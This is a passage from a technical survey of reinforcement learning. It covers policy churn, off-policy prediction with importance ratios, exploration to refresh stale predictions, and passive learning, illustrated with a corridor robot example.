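Zhang and colleagues add a theorem that also covers sharper policies, provided the rewards are small enough. It guarantees that the weights approach a bounded region, but guarantees nothing about how good the resulting policy is.

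They also reran Gordon's example with a softmax policy that included 10% random actions. SARSA chattered at a temperature of 0.01, but the chattering disappeared when they kept that temperature and cut the rewards to a tenth. Cutting the rewards this way has much the same effect as raising the temperature tenfold, because softmax depends only on the ratio of value to temperature. With rewards four times the original size, the weights chattered but didn't diverge. Each curve comes from a single run, so the experiment illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

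Learned values can settle and still produce a poor policy. In Gordon's example, they can settle only where both first actions are valued equally, so a softmax policy takes each of them half the time. The average reward is then −1.5, although always taking the better route would give −1.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, explain both oscillation and settling by dividing the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update pulls the weights towards the point that best fits that region's policy. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can settle there, even if the policy is poor. If the updates on both sides of a boundary push the weights towards it, the weights slide along the boundary until the two pushes cancel, and the policy keeps switching between the greedy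 policies of the two regions.

Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of DQN three times from the same starting weights. The starting policy was close to optimal, and the features could represent the optimal values perfectly. Even so, only one run found the optimal policy. Another settled on a worse one, and the third ended up switching between two suboptimal policies.

### Policy churn in deep networks

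Deep networks also change their greedy policies constantly, though probably for a different reason. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changed a network's highest-valued action. Across 15 Atari video games, it did so in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change that action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

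At that rate, ten million updates change the greedy action in an average state about a million times. Most of these changes can't be improvements. In the game Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after the agent was playing at an arguably optimal level. Many of the changes are harmless, for example when several actions lead to the same result.

Schaul and colleagues think that oscillation of the kind Gordon found is an unlikely cause of churn. Oscillation arises when the approximator can't represent the values of different policies accurately, but their networks had plenty of capacity, and larger networks churned more. They also trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then fixed the distribution of the data, so that changes in the policy could no longer alter it, and the churn continued. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of network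 sizes, because fixing the distribution removes the effect of behaviour on data that drives Young and Sutton's examples. Replacing bootstrapped targets with complete returns made little difference, whereas replacing the deep network with linear function approximation reduced churn dramatically. They propose that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

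Churn matters most for predictions when the target policy is always the current greedy policy, because the prediction is then about a slightly different policy after every update. Predictions about a fixed policy avoid this problem but are still subject to interference.

Churn also helps by making the agent try different actions. DoubleDQN often learned well with ε set to zero after a short initial phase. When Schaul and colleagues also made it act from a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Updating the copy about every 1,000 network updates, or more often, recovered most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces.

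Later work has therefore tried to reduce churn without eliminating it. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn in values and churn in policies feed each other: a stray change in the values misdirects the policy update, and the altered policy then changes the targets for the values. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of past experience at each update and adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on it. For action values, the penalty is the average of

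(new q(s, a) − previous q(s, a))²

over the second batch. CHAIN reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores on simplified Atari games. It also improved most results for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. With networks four times wider than usual, PPO's average score on a simulated four-legged walker rose from 3,014 to 4,917. For two other actor-critic methods, penalising changes in the policy often helped, while penalising changes in the values helped only slightly.

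In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn grows as a network loses plasticity, meaning that it gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. A version of CHAIN for sequences of changing tasks outperformed the methods they compared it with on four groups of benchmarks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) proposes changing the network itself, using special layers that each combine a fixed pathway with a learned one.

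These results mostly concern scores and learning speed, not whether the agent still has accurate values for actions it no longer takes. A penalty on change preserves wrong values as well as right ones.

### Changing the policy slowly

If each new policy stays close to the last one, it visits mostly the same states, and the values fitted there are more likely to be relevant. But small policy changes also make learning slower. According to Sandhu and Parr, with γ = 0.99 the theory guarantees improvement only if no state's action probabilities shift by more than about a quarter of a percentage point per update. Practical methods such as PPO take much larger steps, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

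PPO can still get stuck with wrong values. Sandhu and Parr ran it in a small grid of four connected rooms, where it overestimated the value of places it rarely visited. The policy got worse in those places and then changed to avoid them, so PPO never gathered the data that would have corrected its values.

Their alternative keeps the target policy fixed while a separate behaviour policy collects data. The behaviour policy changes a little each round, and importance ratios correct for the difference between the two policies. When the value estimates stop changing much, the behaviour policy becomes the new target. In the four-rooms environment, the learner kept its first target policy until round 30 and later found the optimal policy.

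The version that waited for stable values had a better average score than PPO on 11 of 16 Atari games. The difference was statistically significant on six, and it was not significantly worse on any game. On simulated robots, its median score was about the same as PPO's, apparently because the importance ratios added noise, and it could do worse where PPO's policy was nearly deterministic.

Changing the policy slowly can't fix the worst-case example, because the left path looks better at every value of p and each small step goes in the wrong direction. A more cautious value estimate doesn't necessarily fix it either. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) keeps the greedy choice but changes how the learner estimates values. When the learner has a model of the world, the estimates never exceed the current policy's true values and never fall from one policy to the next. In the worst-case example,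 the highest shared weights that satisfy this limit are 0 for B and E and −1 for C and D, so the greedy choice is still the left path.

### Keeping the policy stochastic

A softmax policy with a high enough temperature removes the sudden switches and keeps some data coming from every action, but the learner also keeps taking actions it estimates to be worse. For a robot near a wall, some of those actions are collisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the conditions for settling at a single point can force the policy to be nearly uniform, so the learner makes little use of what it has learned.

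The temperature can vary from state to state. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) trains two value networks and raises the temperature in states where they disagree. As the networks come to agree, the policy favours high-valued actions more strongly. On 18 simulated control tasks, this method reduced the differences between policies from separate training runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance of their returns, but it also slowed learning somewhat. The experiments compare separate runs, so they don't show whether the method reduces churn within a run. Hussing and colleagues also found that raising the temperature in every state can increase errors in the values and make the policy harder to improve.

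### Fitting values under a fixed distribution

The designer can also fix in advance how much each state counts in the fit, regardless of the current policy. In the oscillating example, suppose the data always contain one trip to the right for every three to the left. The estimates then stay at 0.75 for B and 1.25 for C, so the greedy policy always goes right. With three trips to the right for every one to the left, the estimates stay at 2.25 for B and 1.75 for C, and the greedy policy always goes left. Both sets of proportions stop the oscillation, but the designer's choice between them determines whether the learner ends up with the better policy.

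In the worst-case example, no fixed mixture of trips helps, so the designer would have to weight the states along each path differently. If the trips are evenly split and errors in B and C count nine times as much as errors in D and E, the estimates become 0.3 for B and 1.7 for C, and the learner goes right. This works because the learner compares B and C when it chooses. It is much harder to identify such states in a building than in a diagram with five states.

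Keeping the distribution fixed also requires data that don't shift with the policy. Young and Sutton warn that a fixed behaviour policy limits what the learner can achieve, because the learner can't follow promising behaviour into new states. When the data come from a different policy than the one the values describe, bootstrapping with shared weights can also make the estimates diverge.

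## Learning about a fixed way of behaving while doing something else

A designer can let the behaviour change instead of restricting it, and have the learner predict what would happen under a fixed target policy, π. For the corridor robot, π always drives forward, so the true values stay at 1 in the near cell and 0.9 in the far cell, however often the robot itself turns away. The robot has to learn these values from the data that its behaviour policy, b, produces.

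### Deriving the importance ratio

Suppose the robot tosses a coin in the near cell and drives forward half the time. Plain TD(0) would average the bumps and the turns and settle around 0.5. Under the target policy every visit would end in a bump, so forward drives are only half as common in the data as they should be. Each one should count double, and the turns should not count at all. The weight that does this is the importance ratio

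ρ = π(a|s) / b(a|s)

and the corrected update is

V(s) ← V(s) + αρ[C + γV(s′) − V(s)]

To see why it works for any pair of policies, write δ for the TD error in the brackets and average ρδ over the actions that b takes:

Σₐ b(a|s) × [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × E[δ | s, a] = Σₐ π(a|s) × E[δ | s, a]

The behaviour probabilities cancel, which leaves the average error the robot would have got in that state if it had followed π. One ratio per update is enough because V(s′) already estimates the return from following π from the next state onwards.

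*Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (Schlegel, Chung and colleagues, 2019) gives this short proof and its one condition, coverage, which means that b must sometimes take every action that π would take. If b never takes one of these actions, that action's term is missing from the left-hand sum, and no weighting of the other actions can replace it.

### The reflex with corrected updates

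The robot now has its reflex back, with a threshold of 0.5, α = 0.1 and V(near) = 0. While V(near) is below the threshold, the robot always drives forward, so ρ = 1, and seven bumps raise V(near) to 0.522 as before. On the eighth approach the robot turns, so ρ = 0 and the update leaves V(near) at 0.522. The reflex therefore stays on, and the robot never hits the wall again. With on-policy learning, it kept hitting the wall on every second approach.

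But 0.522 is only about half the true value, because the reflex cut off the data before the robot had finished learning. Coverage has now failed in the near cell. The error also spreads back to the far cell, where the robot always drives forward, so ρ = 1 and the target is 0.9 × 0.522. V(far) therefore settles at 0.47 instead of 0.9. An engineer could avoid this by training the values fully before switching the reflex on, or could arrange some forward drives in the near cell later. Without those later drives, the robot would also keep predicting 0.522 if somebody took the wall away.

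The position of ρ in the update matters too. Some versions multiply only the target by the ratio:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(ρ[C + γV(s′)] − V(s))

With full coverage, putting ρ in the wrong place like this has the same average effect, but it brings back the forgetting. On a turn the error is −V(s), so V(near) falls from 0.522 to 0.470, exactly as it did on-policy.

Even with full coverage, this version is noisier. When V(near) is already 1, the coin-tossing robot gets an error of +1 after each bump and −1 after each turn. Multiplying the whole error by ρ gives zero in both cases. *Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Methods* (Graves and Ghiassian, 2022) compared the two placements in ten algorithms on a simulated collision task. Correcting the whole error improved learning in all ten and made the step size easier to choose.

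On the robot arm described earlier, predictions faded even with an off-policy method, so off-policy learning does not guarantee that predictions will last. Timing can cause errors. If a robot takes several steps to turn and the first few are still logged as "forward", the ratio for those steps is 1, and the learner counts a safe outcome as evidence about driving forward.

### State values, action values and a fixed target

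Suppose an engineer has trained the robot until all its values are correct for driving forward. From then on it always drives forward in the far cell and always turns in the near cell. Three ways of storing the knowledge in a table end up with different numbers:

| Prediction | Near cell | Far cell |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy state value | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy action value of driving forward | 1 | 0 |
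| Off-policy state value for always driving forward | 1 | 0.9 |

The on-policy state values fall to zero under the new behaviour. The action value q(near, forward) stays at 1 because the robot no longer drives forward in the near cell. The robot still drives forward in the far cell, where SARSA's target is now 0.9 × q(near, turn) = 0. With α = 0.1, q(far, forward) falls from 0.9 to about 0.11 in 20 approaches.

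This drop is correct, since the robot would now turn at the next step. The off-policy prediction stays at 0.9 because its target policy still drives forward in the near cell.

Action values can also be learned for a fixed target policy π. Expected SARSA does this by using C + γΣπ(a′|s′)q(s′, a′) as the update target, which averages over what π would do next. In the corridor this gives 0.9 × q(near, forward) = 0.9. Mahmood, Yu and Sutton (2017) point out in *Multi-step Off-policy Learning Without Importance Sampling Ratios* that the one-step version needs no importance ratio. This is because each action value is defined for a given first action, and the learner calculates the average over the next action instead of sampling it. The learner must keep an estimate for every action, and the robot can still learn about driving forward in the near cell only by doing it.

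A controller deciding whether to leave the far cell needs the value 0, because it can safely drive forward and turn later. If it treated 0.9 as the penalty for driving forward, it would turn a step too early and never use the near cell.

A hazard warning needs the value of 0.9, because the value of 0 is correct only while the reflex works. The fixed-target value also remains correct if an engineer replaces the controller, but the on-policy values must be relearned.

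A robot can keep predictions about two ways of behaving at once. In *Affordance as general value function*, Graves, Günther and Luo (2020) describe such predictions as answers to "what-if" questions about ways of behaving that a robot is considering. At a road junction, for instance, a car could compare the chance of a collision under two policies without predicting exactly when a collision would happen.

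Q-learning is off-policy, but its target policy is the current greedy one, so it doesn't provide the hazard warning. If a bump gives a reward of −1, then q(near, forward) = −1 and q(near, turn) = 0. The value of driving forward from the far cell is 0.9 × max(−1, 0) = 0, the same value as for the controller.

If the designer gives Q-learning the collision cumulant of +1 instead, q(far, forward) becomes 0.9. This value reflects how soon the learner could hit something if it tried. It matches the prediction for always driving forward only because driving forward is the quickest way to hit the wall. The two predictions would differ if the learner were beside a second, closer wall.

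### What rare actions cost

Coverage is a weak condition, since driving forward once in a thousand visits satisfies it. The cost of such rare data shows up in the size of the updates. If the robot drives forward from the near cell with probability ε, each forward drive has ρ = 1/ε, and the update multiplies the remaining error, 1 − V(near), by

1 − α/ε

With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.8, so the error shrinks by a fifth. With ε = 0.01, the factor is −9. One bump then moves V(near) from 0.522 to 5.30, and the next moves it to −37.7, although the prediction should lie between 0 and 1.

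To shrink the error without overshooting, α must be no larger than ε. With α = 0.001, the factor is 0.9 and seven bumps again take V(near) from 0 to 0.522, but the robot now needs about 700 visits to have seven bumps. The same α applies in the far cell, where every ratio is 1, so closing half of a gap there takes 693 updates, compared with seven at α = 0.1. A step size small enough for the largest ratio therefore slows learning everywhere else.

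Random outcomes require an even smaller step. If the wall is replaced with a door that is closed half the time, the true value is 0.5. With α = ε, each forward drive replaces V(near) with the latest outcome, so the estimate jumps between 0 and 1. Averaging over many outcomes requires an α well below ε. The ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/ε − 1, which is 99 when ε = 0.01.

The problem grows when the learner uses multi-step methods such as TD(λ), because these multiply the ratios of successive actions. If the learner drives forward twice in a row, each time with probability 0.01, the two ratios of 100 multiply to 10,000. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, where the ratio for a single action could reach 30. With the step sizes they plotted, a method using full ratios became unstable in some runs at λ = 0.4 and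 in every run at λ = 0.8.

Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task*, call the harm from high variance a hypothesis that nobody has concretely demonstrated. The Mountain Car runs seem to be fairly direct evidence for it. Schlegel and colleagues also measured the variance of updates in a short chain of states with ratios of up to 9. Early in learning, weighted updates varied much more than those of an alternative method, but the difference almost disappeared once the values were accurate. Similarly, a ratio of 100 in the corridor does no harm when the error it multiplies is zero.

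### Limiting the ratios

The simplest remedy is to cap the ratio. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace, which replaces ρ with min(ρ̄, ρ), where ρ̄ is a limit the designer chooses. V-trace was built for a system in which many copies of an agent collect data for one central learner, using policies a few updates behind the learner's. Those policies differ from the learner's much less than "always forward" differs from "almost always turn".

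In a table, the capped update settles at the value of a different policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to

min(ρ̄b(a|s), π(a|s))

The learner evaluates the target policy when the cap is very high and the behaviour policy when it is close to zero. If the target policy always drives forward, turning has zero probability at any cap, so the cap introduces no bias. With a cap of 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the near cell still needs about 700 visits to reach 0.522, but the far cell can learn at its normal speed.

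The bias can be severe when the target policy is random. Suppose the target policy drives forward 90% of the time and the robot does so 1% of the time. With a cap of 1, driving forward gets a weight of 0.01 and turning gets 0.1. The learner therefore evaluates a policy that drives forward only 9% of the time, and V(near) settles at 0.09 instead of 0.9.

When states share weights, capping the ratios biases the predictions again, even for the always-forward target, because the cap changes how much each state counts in the fit. In the earlier version of the corridor where both cells share one weight w, if the robot drives forward in the near cell on one visit in ten, the updates balance at w = 0.91 with uncapped ratios. A cap of 1 makes the near cell's updates count a tenth as much, so the balance becomes 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1w, which gives w = 0.5.

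Other methods limit only the products of ratios that multi-step learning creates. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) presents one such method, Retrace. It learns action values, so the one-step part of its update needs no ratio. When Retrace passes a later error back to an earlier action, it multiplies the error by a series of factors, each capped at 1. Munos and colleagues proved that, when the values are stored in a table, the average update still moves them towards the target policy's true values, however different the two policies are. Capping the factors reduces how much of each later error is passed back, which can slow learning.

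Mahmood and colleagues' method, ABQ, avoids explicit ratios by making λ for each action proportional to b(a|s). This cancels the b(a|s) in the denominator of ρ and keeps every product of λ and ρ at or below 1. As a result, ABQ bootstraps more after actions the robot rarely takes and can't learn from complete returns everywhere, so with shared weights it keeps some of the error that bootstrapping introduces. On Mountain Car, it stayed stable and became more accurate when it used several steps. On a two-state task with ratios of up to 9, the method with full ratios did better at the smallest step size but failed at high λ.

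Ghiassian and Sutton's collision task shows the drawbacks of these limits when the ratios are small. A vehicle moves along eight states towards an obstacle. In the last four states, the behaviour policy drives forward or turns away with equal probability, while the target policy always drives forward. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learner represents the eight states with six features. The study tested 11 algorithms, each with many parameter settings, on 50 runs of 20,000 steps.

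The three methods that limit the products of ratios were versions of V-trace, Tree Backup (an older method that replaces each ratio with the target policy's probability) and ABQ. Their best average error was about 0.16, compared with about 0.10 for the other eight. At λ = 0, where there are no products to limit, they did as well as most of the others. The three probably performed similarly because a forward step in the last four states has a ratio of 2, and each method can reduce its factor to 1, which is equivalent to halving λ. A high λ worked better on this task, and the largest product was only about 16, so the methods lost useful information to solve a fairly mild problem.

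Schlegel and colleagues instead change how often the learner uses each piece of data and keep the size of each update the same. Their method stores recent steps, samples them with probability proportional to ρ, and applies the ordinary TD update. A bump with a ratio of 100 gets about 100 small updates instead of one huge one, so V(near) approaches 1 smoothly.

One experiment used a grid of four rooms, where the learner predicted hitting a wall if it always moved down. In 25 of the states, the behaviour policy moved down only 5% of the time, so the importance sampling ratio for that move was 20. Resampling needed fewer updates than the weighting methods and worked over a wider range of step sizes. It also gave the best results in a driving simulator with ratios of around 1,000. In the grid, capping the ratios at 1 worked better than leaving them uncapped, probably because the target policy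 always took the same action.

Resampling one bump can't provide as much information as 100 separate bumps. If the door was closed on the only stored forward drive, resampling that drive would train the learner to predict that the door is always closed. Once the store contains no forward drives from the near cell, the learner can no longer resample any.

### Horde: many fixed questions on one robot

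Horde applied off-policy learning of this kind to a physical robot. Sutton and colleagues built it from many separate learners, which they called demons. Each demon has its own question and weights, but they all use the same features and learn from the same stream of data. A prediction demon has a given target policy. A control demon learns to maximise some signal, and its target policy is the greedy policy for its own estimates, so this policy changes as the demon learns.

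A prediction demon can also use a control demon's policy, for example to predict how bright the light will be if the robot follows a wall to its end. The prediction changes whenever that policy does, so a designer who wants it to stay about the same behaviour should save a fixed copy of the policy.

Sutton and colleagues chose off-policy learning because a robot's actions rarely match any one target policy for more than a few steps. An on-policy demon could learn only from stretches where the actions matched its target policy until the prediction ended. Horde's demons also learned from shorter matching stretches, using GQ(λ), an algorithm designed to remain stable with shared weights. The computation per step didn't grow over time, and laptops could run thousands of demons while the robot moved.

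The robot, called the Critterbot, had three wheels and a wide range of sensors. In the first experiment, which resembled the corridor, a demon predicted how many time steps the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it kept driving forward, while the robot actually cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. To predict a time, the demon used a cumulant of 1 on every step until a distance sensor passed a threshold. Its predictions closely matched the measured times at three distances. This supports the claim that a demon can learn about one policy while the robot follows another. But because the robot kept approaching the wall, the experiment doesn't test whether a prediction survives once the robot starts avoiding it.

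In the second experiment, a demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor. The predictions changed to fit each setting, as they should when the robot's environment changes.

In the third experiment, eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, all at once, while the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours. The researchers sometimes paused learning and let a demon steer, and by the end all eight performed close to the best possible level. Training one such policy on-policy took about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about twice as long as training them together.

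In the last experiment the robot wandered around its pen for eight and a half hours, choosing at random from 27 combinations of wheel speeds. One control demon then learned from the recorded data how to seek a bright light. Its greedy policy picks a single action in each situation, so on average only one step in 27 matched it, and the ratio on those steps was 27. When the researchers gave the demon control with the robot facing away from the light, the robot typically turned at once and drove towards it.

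## Getting data about what the learner now avoids

The Horde robot picked its wheel speeds at random, so it kept producing some data for every target policy. But a robot that has learned to avoid walls produces no data about hitting them. Off-policy learning can preserve its earlier predictions about collisions, but without new collisions the robot can't test whether those predictions are still accurate.

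### What coverage requires

The behaviour must have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, in every state that policy would reach. McGill University's *Lecture 20*, on off-policy methods, points out that the behaviour must be random in any state where it differs from the target policy. If it always took the same action there, it would miss any other action the target policy might take.

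No reweighting can make up for missing coverage, as two versions of the invented corridor show. One has a wall at the end and the other doesn't, and the robot knows which cell it is in but can't see the wall. As long as it turns in the near cell, both corridors produce the same record of cells, turns and zeros, so any learning algorithm must compute the same prediction for both. But the correct value of V(near) for always driving forward is 1 in one corridor and 0 in the other, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Importance ratios, a larger network or more computing time don't change this.

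The behaviour also has to reach the states in question. If the robot normally turns in the far cell as well, and drives forward in each cell with probability ε, it reaches the wall with probability ε². At ε = 0.1 that is one approach in a hundred, and at ε = 0.01 it is one in ten thousand.

### When somebody removes the wall

Suppose an engineer has trained V(near) to 1 for the target policy of always driving forward, and the reflex now makes the robot turn every time. Somebody then removes the wall. Driving forward would now end the episode with C = 0, so the true value is 0. But every turn still has an importance ratio of zero, so V(near) stays at 1 and the robot keeps avoiding a wall that no longer exists. The robot has retained an outdated prediction and can't correct it while it always turns.

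The on-policy robot with the same reflex was hitting the wall on every second approach, with V(near) alternating between 0.526 and 0.474. Once the wall is removed, the robot drives forward within two approaches and meets nothing. V(near) drops to 0.426, the reflex stays off, and after ten free drives V(near) is 0.165. The robot discovers the change quickly because it kept driving at the wall, but this caused 50 bumps per hundred approaches while the wall was there.

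On-policy learning doesn't guarantee that the robot will discover the removal. If the robot turns by fixed habit, its on-policy prediction is 0 before and after the removal. The prediction is correct each time because it only covers what happens when the robot turns.

### The price of occasional exploration

The simplest remedy is to make the off-policy robot drive forward in the near cell with a small probability ε. The table uses α = 0.1 and an importance ratio capped at 1. Each forward drive therefore moves V(near) a tenth of the way to the outcome, and seven free drives bring it from 1 to below 0.5.

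| ε | Expected bumps per 100 approaches while the wall stands | Average approaches to the first free drive after its removal | Average approaches until V(near) is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 700 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

Halving the number of bumps doubles the delay, so the designer has to decide how long a false alarm may last and how bad each bump is. These figures are averages, and at ε = 0.01 there is a 37% chance that a hundred approaches contain no forward drive.

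Exploration can also depend on how long ago the robot last tried an action. Dyna-Q+, a method from Sutton and Barto's textbook, adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action the agent last tried τ steps ago, where κ is a constant. The textbook tests it on a maze where a shortcut opens after the agent has settled on a longer route. John Weatherwax reproduced this test with the shortcut opening at step 3,000, and found that the agent collected more reward with the bonus than without it at all three amounts of planning tested.

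If a bump in the corridor gives a reward of −1, a turn gives 0, κ is 0.1, and τ counts approaches, the bonus for driving forward outweighs the penalty for a bump after about a hundred approaches. The robot therefore tests the wall about once every hundred approaches. This produces about as many bumps as ε = 0.01, but avoids the long gaps between tests that can occur by chance with random exploration.

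### Trials of the target policy

A designer can also schedule the tests by having the robot follow the target policy from start to finish on every hundredth approach. The robot still bumps into the wall once per hundred approaches, but if the wall is removed, it finds out after 50 approaches on average and never after more than 100. A whole trial also takes the robot to cells that it would hardly ever reach through step-by-step exploration. The importance ratios during the trial are all 1, provided the log records that the robot was following the target policy.

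The engineer can schedule trials to run at low speed or with somebody watching, but the data will then reflect those conditions. For example, if staff close a fire door every evening and the robot tests the corridor only at night, it will learn that the corridor is always blocked, unless its state includes the time of day.

Stopping a trial before any harm happens is safer still, but it can be misleading. Suppose the robot drives from the far cell to the near cell and turns there. Its first step matches the target policy, so the learner updates V(far) towards 0.9 × V(near). The wall is gone but V(near) is still 1, so this target is 0.9, which is already the value of V(far). The engineer sees recent updates to the far cell with zero error, even though both predictions are false. A partial trial helps only if the robot observes something about the last step, for instance by creeping forward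 until a soft whisker touches the wall. That works if the cumulant is contact, but if it is a damaging impact, the whisker gives evidence about a different event.

### Simulated bumps

A simulator can supply any number of bumps without damage, but if its map is out of date, it can simulate a wall that is no longer there. If the robot then learns from a hundred simulated bumps for every real drive without a bump, the average outcome is 100/101, and V(near) stays at about 0.99 even though the robot hit nothing in any of the real tests.

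Dyna-style agents learn a model from experience and use it to generate extra updates. The model can change as they learn, but it can also introduce new errors. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) examines how even small model errors can make these agents fail when the model generates states that don't exist in the real environment. Real experience never corrects the value of such a state, and when the learner bootstraps from it, the error spreads to states that do exist.

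*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* reviews ways to limit the damage. One is to use the model only where the learner is very uncertain, as it is early in training. Another is to correct small model errors with real samples. In the corridor, those samples are forward drives in the near cell, so simulation reduces the number of bumps, but the learner still needs some.

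### Behaviour that learns where to gather data

With thousands of predictions, nobody can schedule a trial for each. In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022) had the agent learn which data to collect. The agent has no outside task. Its reward at each step is the total absolute change in the weights of all its predictions, minus a small constant in most experiments, so the reward is highest where its predictions are still changing.

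The main test is a T-shaped maze with four goals and one prediction for each goal. Each prediction has a fixed target policy that takes the shortest path to its goal, and a cumulant that is zero everywhere else. At two goals, the cumulant is a constant drawn between −10 and 10 for each run. At the third it is noise around a mean of 1, and at the fourth it drifts slowly as a random walk. A learner that gathers data well should visit every goal at first, then gradually stop visiting the constant and noisy goals but keep returning to the drifting one.

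The learner follows the drift by splitting each prediction into two parts. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of future features under the target policy, and the weights w estimate the immediate cumulant from the features. The prediction is ψ(s, a)·w. In the corridor, let the only feature be 1 when the robot drives forward in the near cell. For always driving forward, ψ is 1 in the near cell and 0.9 in the far cell, and with the wall in place w = 1. After the wall is gone, the robot must still make one free drive before w changes. With α = 0.1, that drive lowers w to 0.9, which immediately changes V(near) to 0.9 and V(far) to 0.81. Ordinary TD(0) would leave V(far) unchanged until the robot next left the far cell.

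The agent also uses successor features to choose its actions, through generalised policy improvement (GPI). It predicts how much reward it would collect by taking each action and then following each target policy, and takes the action with the highest prediction. McLeod and colleagues compared GPI with Expected SARSA, which learns action values for the behaviour directly.

The first experiments collected data with a fixed behaviour that followed one target policy to its goal in each episode, much like the scheduled trials above. Successor features gave lower errors than Tree Backup, mainly because they tracked the drifting goal better. When the behaviour was learned, successor features again gave lower errors, and agents using them settled on the drifting goal sooner, while agents using Tree Backup spent too long at the noisy goal. With successor features, GPI and Expected SARSA did about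 equally well in a tabular maze, but GPI was clearly better in a continuous version where positions shared weights.

The last test used Mountain Car, with one prediction about reaching the left wall and another about reaching the hilltop on the right, which is harder. In a master's thesis with the same title, McLeod (2021) reports 30 runs of 250,000 steps. Both learned behaviours gave much lower prediction errors than random actions, but only GPI reached the right hilltop effectively by the end. This is the strongest result because nobody had designed the task to suit the method.

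None of these environments contains anything harmful. If the drifting goal were a wall that kept moving, the agent would keep driving into it, because that is where its predictions change most. A designer could subtract a penalty for each bump, but the penalty would limit how accurate the prediction becomes. In the corridor with α = 0.1, successive bumps change V(near) by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. With a penalty of 0.05 per bump, a robot that can foresee these changes will stop after seven bumps, leaving V(near) at 0.522. With a penalty of 0.01, it will stop after 22, leaving V(near) at 0.902.

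The designer can also specify where each prediction matters. McLeod and colleagues did this in an open square with a goal in each corner. They limited each prediction to its own quarter of the square, and the errors fell. Similarly, if someone needs collision warnings only in a loading bay, the learner doesn't have to bump into things elsewhere to collect data.

Rewarding weight changes doesn't help the robot discover that the wall has gone, because by then it has learned that driving forward changes nothing and has no reason to try again. The agents in the mazes found new changes partly because they took random actions 10% of the time throughout. McLeod and colleagues conclude that such a system needs "never-ending exploration".

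### Learning from another agent's experience

A robot can also learn about bumping from other robots' data. If ten equally busy robots share their data and each drives forward on one approach in a thousand, each robot learns from about one forward drive for every hundred approaches it makes itself, although the group still drives forward on only one approach in a thousand. The learner must either know the probability with which each robot chose its action or use a one-step method that learns action values without importance-sampling ratios. The robots must also be similar enough for one robot's bump to help predict another's.

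With neural networks, learning from data another agent collected is harder than this suggests. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed their design from a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein yoked pairs of young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal visually guided behaviour.

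In the "tandem" version, two Double-DQN networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active network plays an Atari game, and both networks train on the same batches of its experience in the same order. The passive network plays only when tested. Across 57 games, it generally did much worse than the active network, even though the same data had been good enough to train the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest value estimates to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their estimates tended to be similar for the action the active network usually took, and less similar for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network increasingly overestimated some values.

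To test whether bootstrapping from those overestimates caused the gap in scores, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network exactly the same targets as the active one. The overestimation disappeared but most of the gap remained, so bootstrapping amplifies the problem but isn't its main cause.

Changing the data had a larger effect. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive one came closer to matching it. Making the game randomly repeat the previous action, which added no new actions, made no substantial difference. A replay store larger than the usual million steps helped somewhat, mostly by delaying the decline.

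The most informative experiment copies a trained network. The original stops learning and keeps playing, while the copy trains on the data the original generates. The copy starts with the same good policy that produces the data, yet its scores collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. They also collapsed when the copy used SARSA, and when it learned from complete returns with no bootstrapping. With complete returns, its prediction error on the data fell while its values for rarely taken actions became badly wrong, so an engineer who measured only that error would have seen an improvement.

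The stale wall prediction stayed at exactly 1 because a table changes only the entries it updates. A network's prediction for an action the robot no longer takes may drift, so the robot can lose what it had learned as well as lack new evidence.

Further tests support shared weights as the other part of the explanation. Training the passive network more often on the same data made it worse, so it wasn't simply undertrained. On small control tasks, the gap between the active and passive networks shrank when the networks were wider and grew when they were deeper. When the passive network used the active network's first four layers and trained only the final linear layer, it did about as well as the active network. These tests are indirect, since none of them measures the unwanted generalisation itself.

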